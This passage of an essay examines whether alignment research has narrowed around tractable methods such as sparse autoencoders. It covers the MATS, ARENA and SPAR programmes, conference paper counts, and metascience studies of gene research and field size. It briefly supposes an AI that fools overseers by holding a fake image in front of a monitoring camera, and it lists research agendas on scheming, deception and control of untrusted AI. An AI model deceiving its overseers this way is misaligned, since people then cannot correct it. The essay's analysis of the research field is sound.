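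ARENA surveys its participants at the start and on the last day, so the surveys can't measure which methods they use afterwards. The argument that training exercises narrow later research relies on Kuhn's general account of scientific training and on how closely the exercises match the field's standard recipes.

### Projects that have to finish on time

In a 12-week MATS fellowship, one large group of mentors begins with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, and MATS assigns projects from the second week, which leaves about ten weeks before fellows present their results. A fellow who runs circuit discovery on a new task will probably have something to present by then, while one who takes on an open theoretical question may have nothing.

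Fellows also need results for their careers. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that more than 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle. A MATS mentor who replied to Kidd's post wrote that fellows gain most from projects other people can easily assess, even if their mentors want them to spend the time thinking. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session were shallow, but granted that deep work is hard to finish in three months. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme.

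Extensions weaken this argument, since a fellow who gets one can spend more than a year on a problem. But MATS offers them to fellows who have shown strong research potential in the first few months, so new fellows still have a reason to start with something that gives early results.

A short project can also challenge the popular method. Testing a method against a baseline fits well into a few months, because the method, the data and the measure of success already exist. MATS trained many people to work on SAEs, but it also helped produce some of the best evidence against them, the comparison of SAE-based and ordinary probes by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. Joshua Engels was the MATS fellow on that project.

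### Mentors who choose people and topics

MATS has described its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied, wanting about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80 fellows. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten. MATS accepted those who averaged at least 7. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it worried that its advisers might share a bias.

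In that round MATS accepted relatively few interpretability researchers and relatively many who worked on evaluations or on overseeing and controlling AI systems. It had earlier planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability, and has described its aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets". This is evidence that a programme can counteract a field's popularity. But interpretability had a somewhat larger share of the fellows than of the mentors, so counting only mentors would understate how many newcomers entered interpretability.

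As more people apply to mentor, the advisers' tastes matter more. Kidd reports that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. He also says the programme has moved increasingly from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. One critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, that he thought both did important research, and that the decision was informed by advisers in their field and feedback from past fellows. The loss of two mentors is weak evidence of a trend, but Kidd's own description of the programme's direction is stronger evidence.

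A single mentor can also influence many newcomers. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows (MATS, *Neel Nanda*). For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned to put about 32 candidates through his five-week online training and keep about eight for the research phase. The candidates he turns away would still spend five weeks learning how he thinks research should work.

Nanda has changed his mind since the SAE boom, and his fellows' projects have probably changed with him. His stream now covers whatever seems useful for safety, including simply reading a model's written reasoning. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he told Wiblin that interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. MATS also lists Lee Sharkey, another researcher who gave up on SAEs, as a mentor.

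These changes suggest that fewer MATS fellows have worked on SAEs since 2025, but MATS doesn't report its projects by method. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers still work on SAEs and related methods. Without a comparable figure for 2024, that estimate can't show how far the work has declined.

Mentors who change topics quickly make a training programme less likely to lock the field into an outdated method, but they don't reduce the risk that everyone will move together. If a few popular mentors change direction in the same year, their fellows may all follow, like Kitcher's imagined chemists, and leave nobody working on the old approach.

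SPAR may pass methods on even faster. It usually looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone can learn a method at MATS one year and teach it at SPAR the next. According to an older version of its website, mentors choose both the project and the people who work on it. This suits busy mentors with a good project, but gives newcomers little chance to pursue unusual ideas of their own.

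### Selecting for engineering skill

ARENA looks mainly for people who are likely to pursue AI safety and have the technical aptitude for it, especially in Python. Applicants to its January 2026 course took a coding test like those software companies use in job interviews. If the main programmes select good engineers, more newcomers may prefer problems that engineering can solve, whatever the exercises or mentors encourage.

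The most detailed evidence comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned and apparently internal analysis of the programme's application data. For summer 2026, MATS used AI to score applicants for empirical research. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another part of the analysis, gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark was for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. The two kinds of engineering therefore made up 28% of the total mark, and mathematics 7%.

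Research skills counted for more than engineering, but MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer. An outstanding researcher from a distant field could lose 20 points out of 100, compared with 28 for an applicant with no engineering skill. This adjustment may narrow the intake as much as the weight on engineering does, because it favours people who have already done similar research.

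MATS has also used a standard coding test. Across three cohorts, scores predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The low correlation is limited evidence against the test, because only admitted applicants were rated and most of them had probably scored well, leaving little variation in their scores. Still, the analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. If the analyst is right, MATS has been rejecting applicants for lacking a skill that made little difference to mentors' ratings of fellows.

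It is harder to tell whether theorists are at a disadvantage. Applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts them in each one they chose:

| Track | Applied | Ranked by a mentor | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 (8.7%) | 107 (6.4%) |
| Theory | 687 | 75 (10.9%) | 36 (5.2%) |

Mentors wanted a larger share of the people who chose theory, but a smaller share of them got offers, possibly because theory had too few places. If so, recruiting more theorists would not help unless MATS also found more mentors for them. But this is uncertain because people could choose more than one track. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, so at most 19 had chosen theory but not empirical.

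Kidd approves of the emphasis on running experiments. He says more and more mentors care mainly about research ability, usually in machine learning, and less about whether a fellow knows the strategic arguments about AI risk. He also thinks the balance may shift back as AI takes over more routine experiments, which would make a programme that selects mostly for coding look badly out of date.

### What would have happened without the programmes

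The programmes help people get started. ARENA's participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, about twice as long as the course. TARA's participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum independently at 41.8% on average. People who have just enjoyed a course may exaggerate how much they needed it, but some would probably have given up without it.

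Some alumni go on to develop unusual research agendas. MATS alumni co-founded Timaeus, which studies how networks develop during training, and Simplex, which uses ideas from physics to study what networks represent. Students in every science also begin with recipes, and a newcomer who has replicated a few papers can more easily notice what those papers left out. But a doctoral student usually has several years between the first exercises and supervising anyone, while an alignment researcher may have much less time.

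None of this shows whether alumni work on a narrower range of problems than they otherwise would have. Showing that would require comparing them with similar people who didn't attend. The 63 people MATS put on its waiting list in summer 2026 are a possible comparison group. Mentors had ranked both them and the 126 people who received offers, so the two groups should be more alike than fellows and ordinary rejected applicants.

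A few years after a training programme, someone who didn't know which applicants had attended could classify each applicant's research by question and method. The researchers would also need to know what applicants wanted to work on when they applied, and keep track of those who left the field. The usual method of comparing people just above and just below a cut-off score wouldn't work well, because applicants who only just reached the final stage almost never got a place. Drawing lots when a mentor can't decide between two candidates would work better.

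One cohort would not be enough, because with groups of 126 and 63, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points in the share of people using a given method could easily be due to chance. Pooling cohorts would help, and MATS now runs three a year. But people on the waiting list can join another programme or work through ARENA's exercises at home, which would make the effect of attending look smaller than it is.

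The comparison should also cover the range of methods within each group, since fellows could all do good work of the same kind. Even if alumni used a narrower range of methods, the programmes might not have drawn anyone away from neglected problems. Some fellows who work on popular methods might otherwise have left alignment research.

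## Whether the field has moved away from its hardest problems

John Wentworth thinks alignment research loses people who have no results to show. In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, an imaginary newcomer named Alice gets nowhere on a hard problem and quits, while Bob gets results on an easier one and stays. Wentworth had hoped the field would acquire a paradigm and then speed up, but he now calls that hope "basically dead". He thinks most researchers have settled on easy problems instead of ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

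In the essay, Wentworth assumes that most researchers do this, refers sceptics to older essays, and tries to explain how it happened. Evidence that researchers have moved away from the hardest problems has to come from elsewhere.

### Why researchers might turn away

One of Wentworth's hard problems is finding out what an AI knows when the AI can tamper with the sensors. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that people monitor through a camera. If the AI can hold a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, people may not notice a theft. They then can't correct the AI by trial and error, and training that rewards a good image will also reward a fake one.

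A third imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices this difficulty and briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start and reflexively goes back to something easier. She may justify this by assuming that no tampering happens, by calling the easier version useful progress, or by saying that her work is for near-term AI, which can solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work helps with superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

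AI companies may encourage the same choice. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another has views that, read generously, might permit racing. The executive adopts the second adviser's views because they are more convenient, and the company ends up with an even more convenient version of them.

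Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He believes most newcomers in recent years came through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He describes them as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates who lack the technical background to see how to start on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

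### What the replies dispute

One critic replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlight search is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that it becomes a mistake only when they ignore whether the problem matters. The critic also defended Carol's excuses as ordinary ways of solving hard problems, since mathematicians add assumptions to understand a problem better and engineers often solve an easier version first.

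The same critic doubts that anyone can work directly on what Wentworth calls the core problems. The worry that nobody knows what is going on inside a large network doesn't give a researcher a specific task. But a researcher can try to edit a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. On this view, researchers make progress by turning worries into tasks, and have to keep checking that the tasks are still relevant to the worries.

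Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about superintelligence helped found the field. Someone who works on the supposed core may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem. The critic gives the example of decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, and tentatively estimates that it once took 30% of alignment researchers' time. The critic thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment group, had concentrated on decision theory partly because that was the problem it could best hire people for. If so, theorists too have let practical convenience influence which problems they study.

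Leo Gao compared alignment with the history of language models. Sceptics long insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns, so scaling them up brought nobody closer to real intelligence. Many academics thought little of GPT-2 when it appeared. Work that later proved important hadn't looked like progress on the hard problem. Gao also pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and that a few people do good work anyway, so *The Field of AI Alignment* holds alignment to an unusually high standard. Wentworth answered that he worries less about the amount of poor work than about its popularity.

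Part of this disagreement is about time. Another participant, who shares Wentworth's concern, thinks the field as it was in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outward from easy ones, but would take far too long. But a short deadline isn't clearly a reason to prefer Wentworth's alternative, because theoretical work is slow too.

Some readers doubted that Carol's reflex is real. One argued that researchers earn respect for pointing out an important new difficulty, such as sensor tampering. In that case Alice did have something to show for her months of work, namely a clear account of why her problem is hard. But the respect probably wouldn't last if she spent three more years on the difficulty without solving it, because she would have little more to publish.

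The participants' impressions conflict, though both could be right about the people they had met. One had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked good for the main problem, but was talking mostly about people close to a few established organisations.

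Wentworth's remedy has weaker support than his diagnosis. A later reviewer of the essay wrote that it misdescribes MATS fellows' technical background, and the critic who defended tractable work said a typical fellow is now a physics PhD or a technical professional. If such people also choose easy problems, recruiting more of them won't change much. The critic would instead change the rewards, for example by paying more to researchers whose progress is hard to show and holding workshops for work that conferences wouldn't recognise.

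### Six papers and eight papers

Silva's count of papers at ten AI conferences shows how the mix of safety topics changed. Multiplying each topic's share by the year's total gives the approximate number of papers on that topic. Researchers in agent foundations study the theory of goal-directed systems, including how an agent could rewrite itself and keep the same goals.

| Topic | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
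|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% | 6 | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |
| All safety papers | 100% | 100% | 34 | 1,282 |

The number of agent foundations papers rose from six to eight, but their share of all papers fell almost thirtyfold because the total grew 38-fold. Keeping the same share would have required about 226 agent foundations papers in 2025.

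The 2020 share rests on only 34 papers, so one more or fewer would have moved it by about three percentage points. Silva marks shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers. But chance can't explain the whole fall. Treating these papers as a random sample gives a range of roughly 8% to 34% for the 2020 share, and even 8% is far above 0.6%.

Conference authors kept writing about agent foundations, but the topic accounted for almost none of the growth. The conferences also accepted nearly three times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2020, and the share on agent foundations fell by about half.

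Researchers may have avoided the topic for reasons other than its difficulty. One person who replied to Wentworth pointed out that MIRI had done the most to promote agent foundations. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Newcomers who believed this would have chosen something else even if they were willing to work on hard problems.

The category that grew most includes attacks on models and defences against those attacks, as well as alignment training (work on getting models to behave as intended) and the few papers on scheming. Wentworth would probably count most of this work as easy, but a paper's topic isn't enough to establish that.

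Interpretability is harder to classify. In the comments on his essay, Wentworth distinguished it from most mainstream alignment research and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. By that standard, work he considers promising became a smaller part of the field even as the number of papers grew about 22-fold.

All these shares depend on what counts as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes much more work on making ordinary machine learning reliable. Silva found 1,882 of the papers it counts as safety in her own collection, but her method classed only 27% of these as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. Under the broader definition, agent foundations' share would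 probably have been much smaller in 2020 and fallen less steeply.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety research is from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and linked authors who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about half if authors were paired at random. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, so a fairly small number of people provide much of the contact between the groups.

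The 83.1% figure may overstate the divide. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by counting safety keywords and ethics keywords, and 51% of the authors in their network had a mixture of both. Their percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are arithmetically consistent if the calculation either leaves out those authors' collaborations or assigns each author to one side.

Even a sharp divide between safety and ethics would be weak evidence that safety researchers avoid hard problems, because they could work almost entirely with one another and still pursue many different questions. Wentworth wants theorists to interact less with the wider field because he thinks it rewards the wrong work.

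### Theory outside the conferences

Conference papers are a particularly poor guide to theoretical work, because many alignment theorists publish on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Silva's count leaves out those posts. It also leaves out ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises, which isn't among the ten conferences counted. The reviewer who disputed Wentworth's description of MATS fellows also wrote that the field was growing every year, including many approaches to agent foundations.

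Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers forum posts as well as papers. It gives estimates of the number of full-time workers on many research agendas, and guesses at how difficult a version of alignment each agenda is meant to handle. In its worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people at the first attempt.

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Difficulty it is meant for |
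|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | Worst case |
| Attacking current models | More than 100 | Average |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | Average |
| Testing for deception | 30–80 | Worst case |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | Worst case |
| Getting safe work from untrusted AI | 5–50 | Worst case |
| Predicting networks' behaviour by formal argument | 1–10 | Worst case |

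The largest group is missing from the table because it has no difficulty label. It consists of more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, who adjust trained models to improve their behaviour. By contrast, eight theoretical agendas are estimated to have at most ten people each and between 14 and 73 in total, though there is no estimate for agent foundations.

By these estimates, far more people work on current models than on theory. But that doesn't mean more people work on easy problems, and Wentworth doesn't claim that only theorists make progress on the hard ones. Up to 200 people are trying to reverse-engineer networks with the worst case in mind. Another 20 to 40 work on extracting latent knowledge, the topic Alice and Carol gave up. Wentworth could answer that these people study versions without the sensor problem. He may be right, but someone would have to read their work to find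 out, because a count of topics doesn't distinguish versions with the sensor problem from those without it.

The estimates are rough. Arb Research's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the agendas. They say they mostly capture work on problems that people can already write papers about, so they probably miss some of the vaguer early work that Wentworth wants more of. The estimates can also count the same person twice. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page from the same project, gives an estimate of 30 to 60 people and names ten of them. The project's entry for miscellaneous interpretability work gives the same estimate and ten names.

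Arb Research also estimates that the field grows about 20% a year, but the number of safety papers Silva counted more than doubled, from 580 in 2024 to 1,282 in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, much of the increase came from people Arb Research doesn't count as part of the field, such as machine learning researchers taking up a safety topic, or from each researcher writing more papers. Either could happen without any alignment researchers dropping hard problems.

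### Problems, methods and tools

The conference counts support a narrower claim than Wentworth's. They show that almost all the growth in safety papers was on topics other than agent foundations. They can't show how many people behaved like Alice, because they don't track researchers from one topic to another. Agent foundations is also only one candidate for the hardest problem. Silva found 113 papers mainly about scalable oversight, compared with 37 on agent foundations. Some of those 113 may address only easy versions of the problem, but supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors is close to the problem Carol couldn't solve.

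The evidence about methods mostly doesn't show change over time. Across all six years, 37.6% of the safety papers Silva studied analysed a model's internals and 21.4% designed attacks. Nearly all used automated metrics, but she gives no yearly figures for methods, so reliance on these metrics could be growing, shrinking or unchanged since the field began. Papers that use automated metrics can also differ in almost every other way.

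Arb Research's lists of recent work hint that standard methods make publishing easier. Sparse coding has 44 listed outputs for an estimated 50 to 100 people, while reverse engineering has 33 for twice as many people. But Wentworth's work on how minds form concepts, one of the theoretical agendas, has ten outputs for at most ten people. The lists are selective and count a forum post the same as a long paper, so they are weak evidence about productivity. They do suggest that theorists can produce visible work when work outside conferences is counted.

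Neither count shows which software researchers used, but the changes in topic offer a weak test of whether good tools draw people to a problem. Interpretability researchers gained TransformerLens, free SAEs and a website for exploring them during these years, yet interpretability's share of safety papers fell by more than 20 percentage points. If free tools were the main influence on what people chose to study, that share should not have fallen so far. The test is weak because attacks on chat models also became easier to run and score, and because interpretability's share might have fallen further without its tools.

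## What studies of other sciences show about concentration

Counts of conference papers can show that alignment researchers gathered around certain topics, but not whether the field lost anything as a result. Other sciences have longer records, and researchers have sometimes compared areas that narrowed with similar areas that didn't. Most of the best evidence comes from biomedicine, where databases link millions of papers to particular genes, drugs and diseases.

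### Genes that are easy to study

Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, and biologists concentrate on a small minority of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tested how much of this pattern they could predict from the genes themselves. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of its product in cells. A model trained on these features predicted how many papers biologists had published on genes left out of its training, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual numbers. A model using only 15 of the features predicted almost as well, and earlier researchers had suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study by traditional methods.

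Biologists also kept studying the genes they had started with. The 16% of genes they had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Some of this attention makes sense, since the most-studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. One neglected gene, C1orf106, has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, yet nobody had followed it up until shortly before the study.

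This resembles the charge against alignment research quite closely, but it doesn't measure the harm from concentration. A gene that is four times as important as another may deserve more than four times as many papers if each result makes the next experiment more informative. Some features that make a gene easy to study, such as being active in many tissues, may also make it more important.

The same study has some of the best evidence in favor of focus. Biologists do much of their work on a few convenient species, including mice, fruit flies and yeast. Papers that reported a new human gene cited research on nonhuman genes unusually often. Stoeger and colleagues also used a model to predict when each human gene would be discovered. When they added the dates when biologists first described the gene's counterparts in other species, the rank correlation between predicted and actual discovery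 dates rose from 0.48 to 0.71. Concentrating on a few species therefore seems to have sped up the discovery of human genes, although genes with no counterpart in other species remain less studied.

Model organisms give alignment researchers weaker grounds for generalizing than they give biologists. A mouse gene resembles its human counterpart because both descend from the same ancestral gene, but a flaw that researchers plant in an AI model has no such connection to one that arises in ordinary training.

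Biologists also kept neglecting genes after it became practical to study them. About 27% of human genes had never been the subject of a full paper, but data that could guide experiments already existed for 83% of these. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that, with rare exceptions, the Human Genome Project was not enough to get biologists to explore new genes. They add that junior scientists who choose little-studied genes may risk their careers. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* traces much of the neglect to the stage when researchers write up their results. Little-studied genes often turn up as hits in large experiments, but researchers then drop them.

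The urgency of the pandemic did not obviously change this habit. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that genome-wide experiments had flagged genes likely to matter in the disease, but that researchers had so far ignored the ones that weren't already well studied. It was too early to know how important those genes were, and some follow-up work may already have been under way. Still, this makes me doubt that alignment researchers would return to neglected problems just because tools for them became available or time was short.

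### When a decent option hides a better one

Accurate information can also lead sensible people to stop exploring too early. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show how. Five people choose among five projects, see what the chosen projects were worth, and then choose again. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Several people can choose the same project without reducing its value.

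If nobody knows anything at the start, people try different projects. Each person can expect 3.6 in the first round and 11.0 in the second, when everyone can move to the best project found. If everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6, anyone who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 on average in the first round and gains only 1.8 on average in the second, from the chance of finding a 15. So everyone chooses the known project in both rounds and gets 12 instead of an expected 14.6. They would all do better if they all explored, but each would rather leave the exploring to others.

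Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online game in which groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Diamonds were worth 11 to 12, rubies 6 or 7, and topazes 1 to 3. Some groups began with no information, while others saw what was in one mountain.

| What players saw at the start | Hidden mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
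| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Seeing a ruby more than halved the chance of finding a diamond but lowered earnings by only about five percentage points, because rubies were still worth having. Seeing a diamond raised earnings by about 26 points. These earnings results are somewhat reassuring for someone who expects alignment to advance through many modest improvements, since a shared lead lowered earnings only slightly when it was mediocre and raised them substantially when it was excellent. The lower chance of finding a diamond matters more to someone who thinks the field needs one outstanding idea.

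Competition reduced the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, seeing a ruby lowered the probability of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this drop could be due to chance. When only the first player earned anything, the effect disappeared. This fits the argument that rewarding whoever is first encourages researchers to leave a crowded programme.

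Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. A 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. Much of the later research focused on it, and nobody identified the gene responsible until 1999. Early research on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

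For a broader test, they used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They compared diseases whose strongest known genetic link by 2000 was middling with diseases whose strongest known link was weak. After adjusting for the type of disease and the number of papers, the diseases with a middling link were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have had a breakthrough by 2019, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. These figures come from the main results table. The abstract and introduction give 16 points and 2.8 years, possibly from an earlier analysis, since the introduction also mentions fewer diseases.

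Some diseases may have middling leads because they have no strong gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a difference in timing. Researchers study genes with mouse counterparts about 2.6 years earlier, largely for convenience, so if many of a disease's convenient genes happen to be middling, researchers are more likely to find a middling lead first. This method gives much larger effects, a 60-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of almost 16 years. I would not rely on these numbers, because the comparison group includes diseases that had their breakthrough by 2000, and because a disease with many middling genes may also have fewer strong ones.

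A more convincing check covers only diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, so each had a strong gene to find. Among these diseases, breakthroughs still took longer where the early lead was middling. The results on competition are less clear. The effect was 16.5 points for diseases with the fewest investigators and 4.4 points for those with the most, but the second estimate has a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

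This study comes closest to measuring harm from narrowing. The delay of 1.7 years is about 8% of the average wait for a breakthrough. If the same proportion held in alignment, a programme that would otherwise take five years would take about five months longer, which could matter to people who expect very capable systems soon. But the players knew how common diamonds were, and geneticists often had good reason to think a responsible gene existed. Nobody knows how likely it is that a much better alignment method exists, and in the model, people lose nothing by settling for a decent project if great ones are rare enough.

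### The same people and the same methods

Concentration can also make a field's findings less reliable. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity against a large set of experiments performed by robots. They counted a claim as replicated if the effect went in the same direction. About 56% replicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

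They then examined 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robot experiments produced a clear result. A claim's research community counted as centralised if a few people had written most of the papers about it. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. For example, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, a similar claim from the most centralised one would have about a 52% chance.

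Claims also replicated more often when the papers behind them used different methods. But when Danchev and colleagues considered all the factors together, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect. Papers that shared authors also tended to share methods, so we can't tell from the study whether sharing a method does much harm by itself. The study is therefore weaker evidence against standard tools than its main result suggests.

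The study also suggests that a field can benefit when many groups work on one question, as long as the groups are reasonably independent. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5% more often than chance would predict, compared with 19% for claims with little support, usually a single paper. Papers with authors in common agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams, so some of the agreement within a close community is probably weak evidence that a claim is true.

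Danchev and colleagues only observed these patterns, and the causation could be reversed. A strong effect is easy to reproduce, so it may attract more independent teams. Even so, the warning seems relevant to alignment, where a few mentors train many people and many groups use the same models and SAEs. Five papers from such groups may provide fewer than five independent tests. But when the models and code are public, an outsider can repeat an alignment experiment much more cheaply than a drug experiment.

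A prominent scientist may also discourage other people from entering a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. It compares 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. The working-paper version puts the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%.

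Many of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure; the stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Some evidence also suggests that fewer people entered after a star's death if the subfield had settled on a narrow set of techniques or ideas.

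The timing of a death usually has little to do with the state of a subfield, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of large and small fields. But citations can't show whether the newcomers' work was better than what the star would have done. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying their findings to fields structured differently from the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, partly separate subfields.

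Alignment research can change direction while its prominent researchers are still active, as it did when Nanda's team turned away from sparse autoencoders. This kind of change may leave less room for outsiders than a prominent researcher's departure would.

### Attention in large fields

A field may also become harder to redirect as it grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. In a subject with 1,000 new papers a year, the predicted correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.25. With 100,000 new papers a year it was 0.74, which means the same papers stayed near the top.

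Chu and Evans also used a measure that counts a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. They suggest that readers faced with too many papers rely on the ones they already know, and that new ideas arriving together compete for attention before any of them can spread.

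*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* considers an explanation closer to Kuhn's. A young field might explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then allow it to grow. In that case, growth and stable citations would both result from success. Chu and Evans find that field size matters even after they account for time, but they can't rule out other causes. Citations also measure attention rather than progress, so the study doesn't show that large fields learn less than they could.

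Alignment is still near the small end of this range. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers for 2025, and in fields of about that size the leading papers change quickly. If that number doubled every year, it would pass 10,000 in 2028. But many safety researchers also read and cite machine learning papers, so they may already face the overload of a much larger field.

### AI as a research tool

AI is another kind of shared tool, and scientists outside computer science have now used it long enough to provide evidence about its effects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84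 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

Hao and colleagues measured breadth by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then comparing how much of that space equal-sized samples covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less space than the others, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. This is fairly good evidence that scientists use a tool where it is easiest to apply.

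Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their study is weaker evidence that science as a whole has narrowed. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. The other 99.25% could have become more varied in the same period. AI papers may also look more alike partly because they describe similar methods in similar words. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

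Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a larger difference with a simpler measure. They calculated, across 143 million papers and other works, how much of each field's output fell within its five most common topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for works that used AI. They did not adjust these percentages for publication year, type and language, as they did in their other comparisons. The database also has topics such as "Machine Learning in Materials Science", which consist of AI papers almost by definition.

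Castro-Torres and colleagues think scientists are using AI in the few places where it currently fits, and that much of its potential remains unused. If so, some of the concentration could fade as the tools improve. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how scientists use it. This is compatible with the finding that AI concentrates research, because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group stay close together. Hao and colleagues also found that an AI paper and the papers citing it covered a slightly wider range of research than a comparable group around a paper that didn't use AI.

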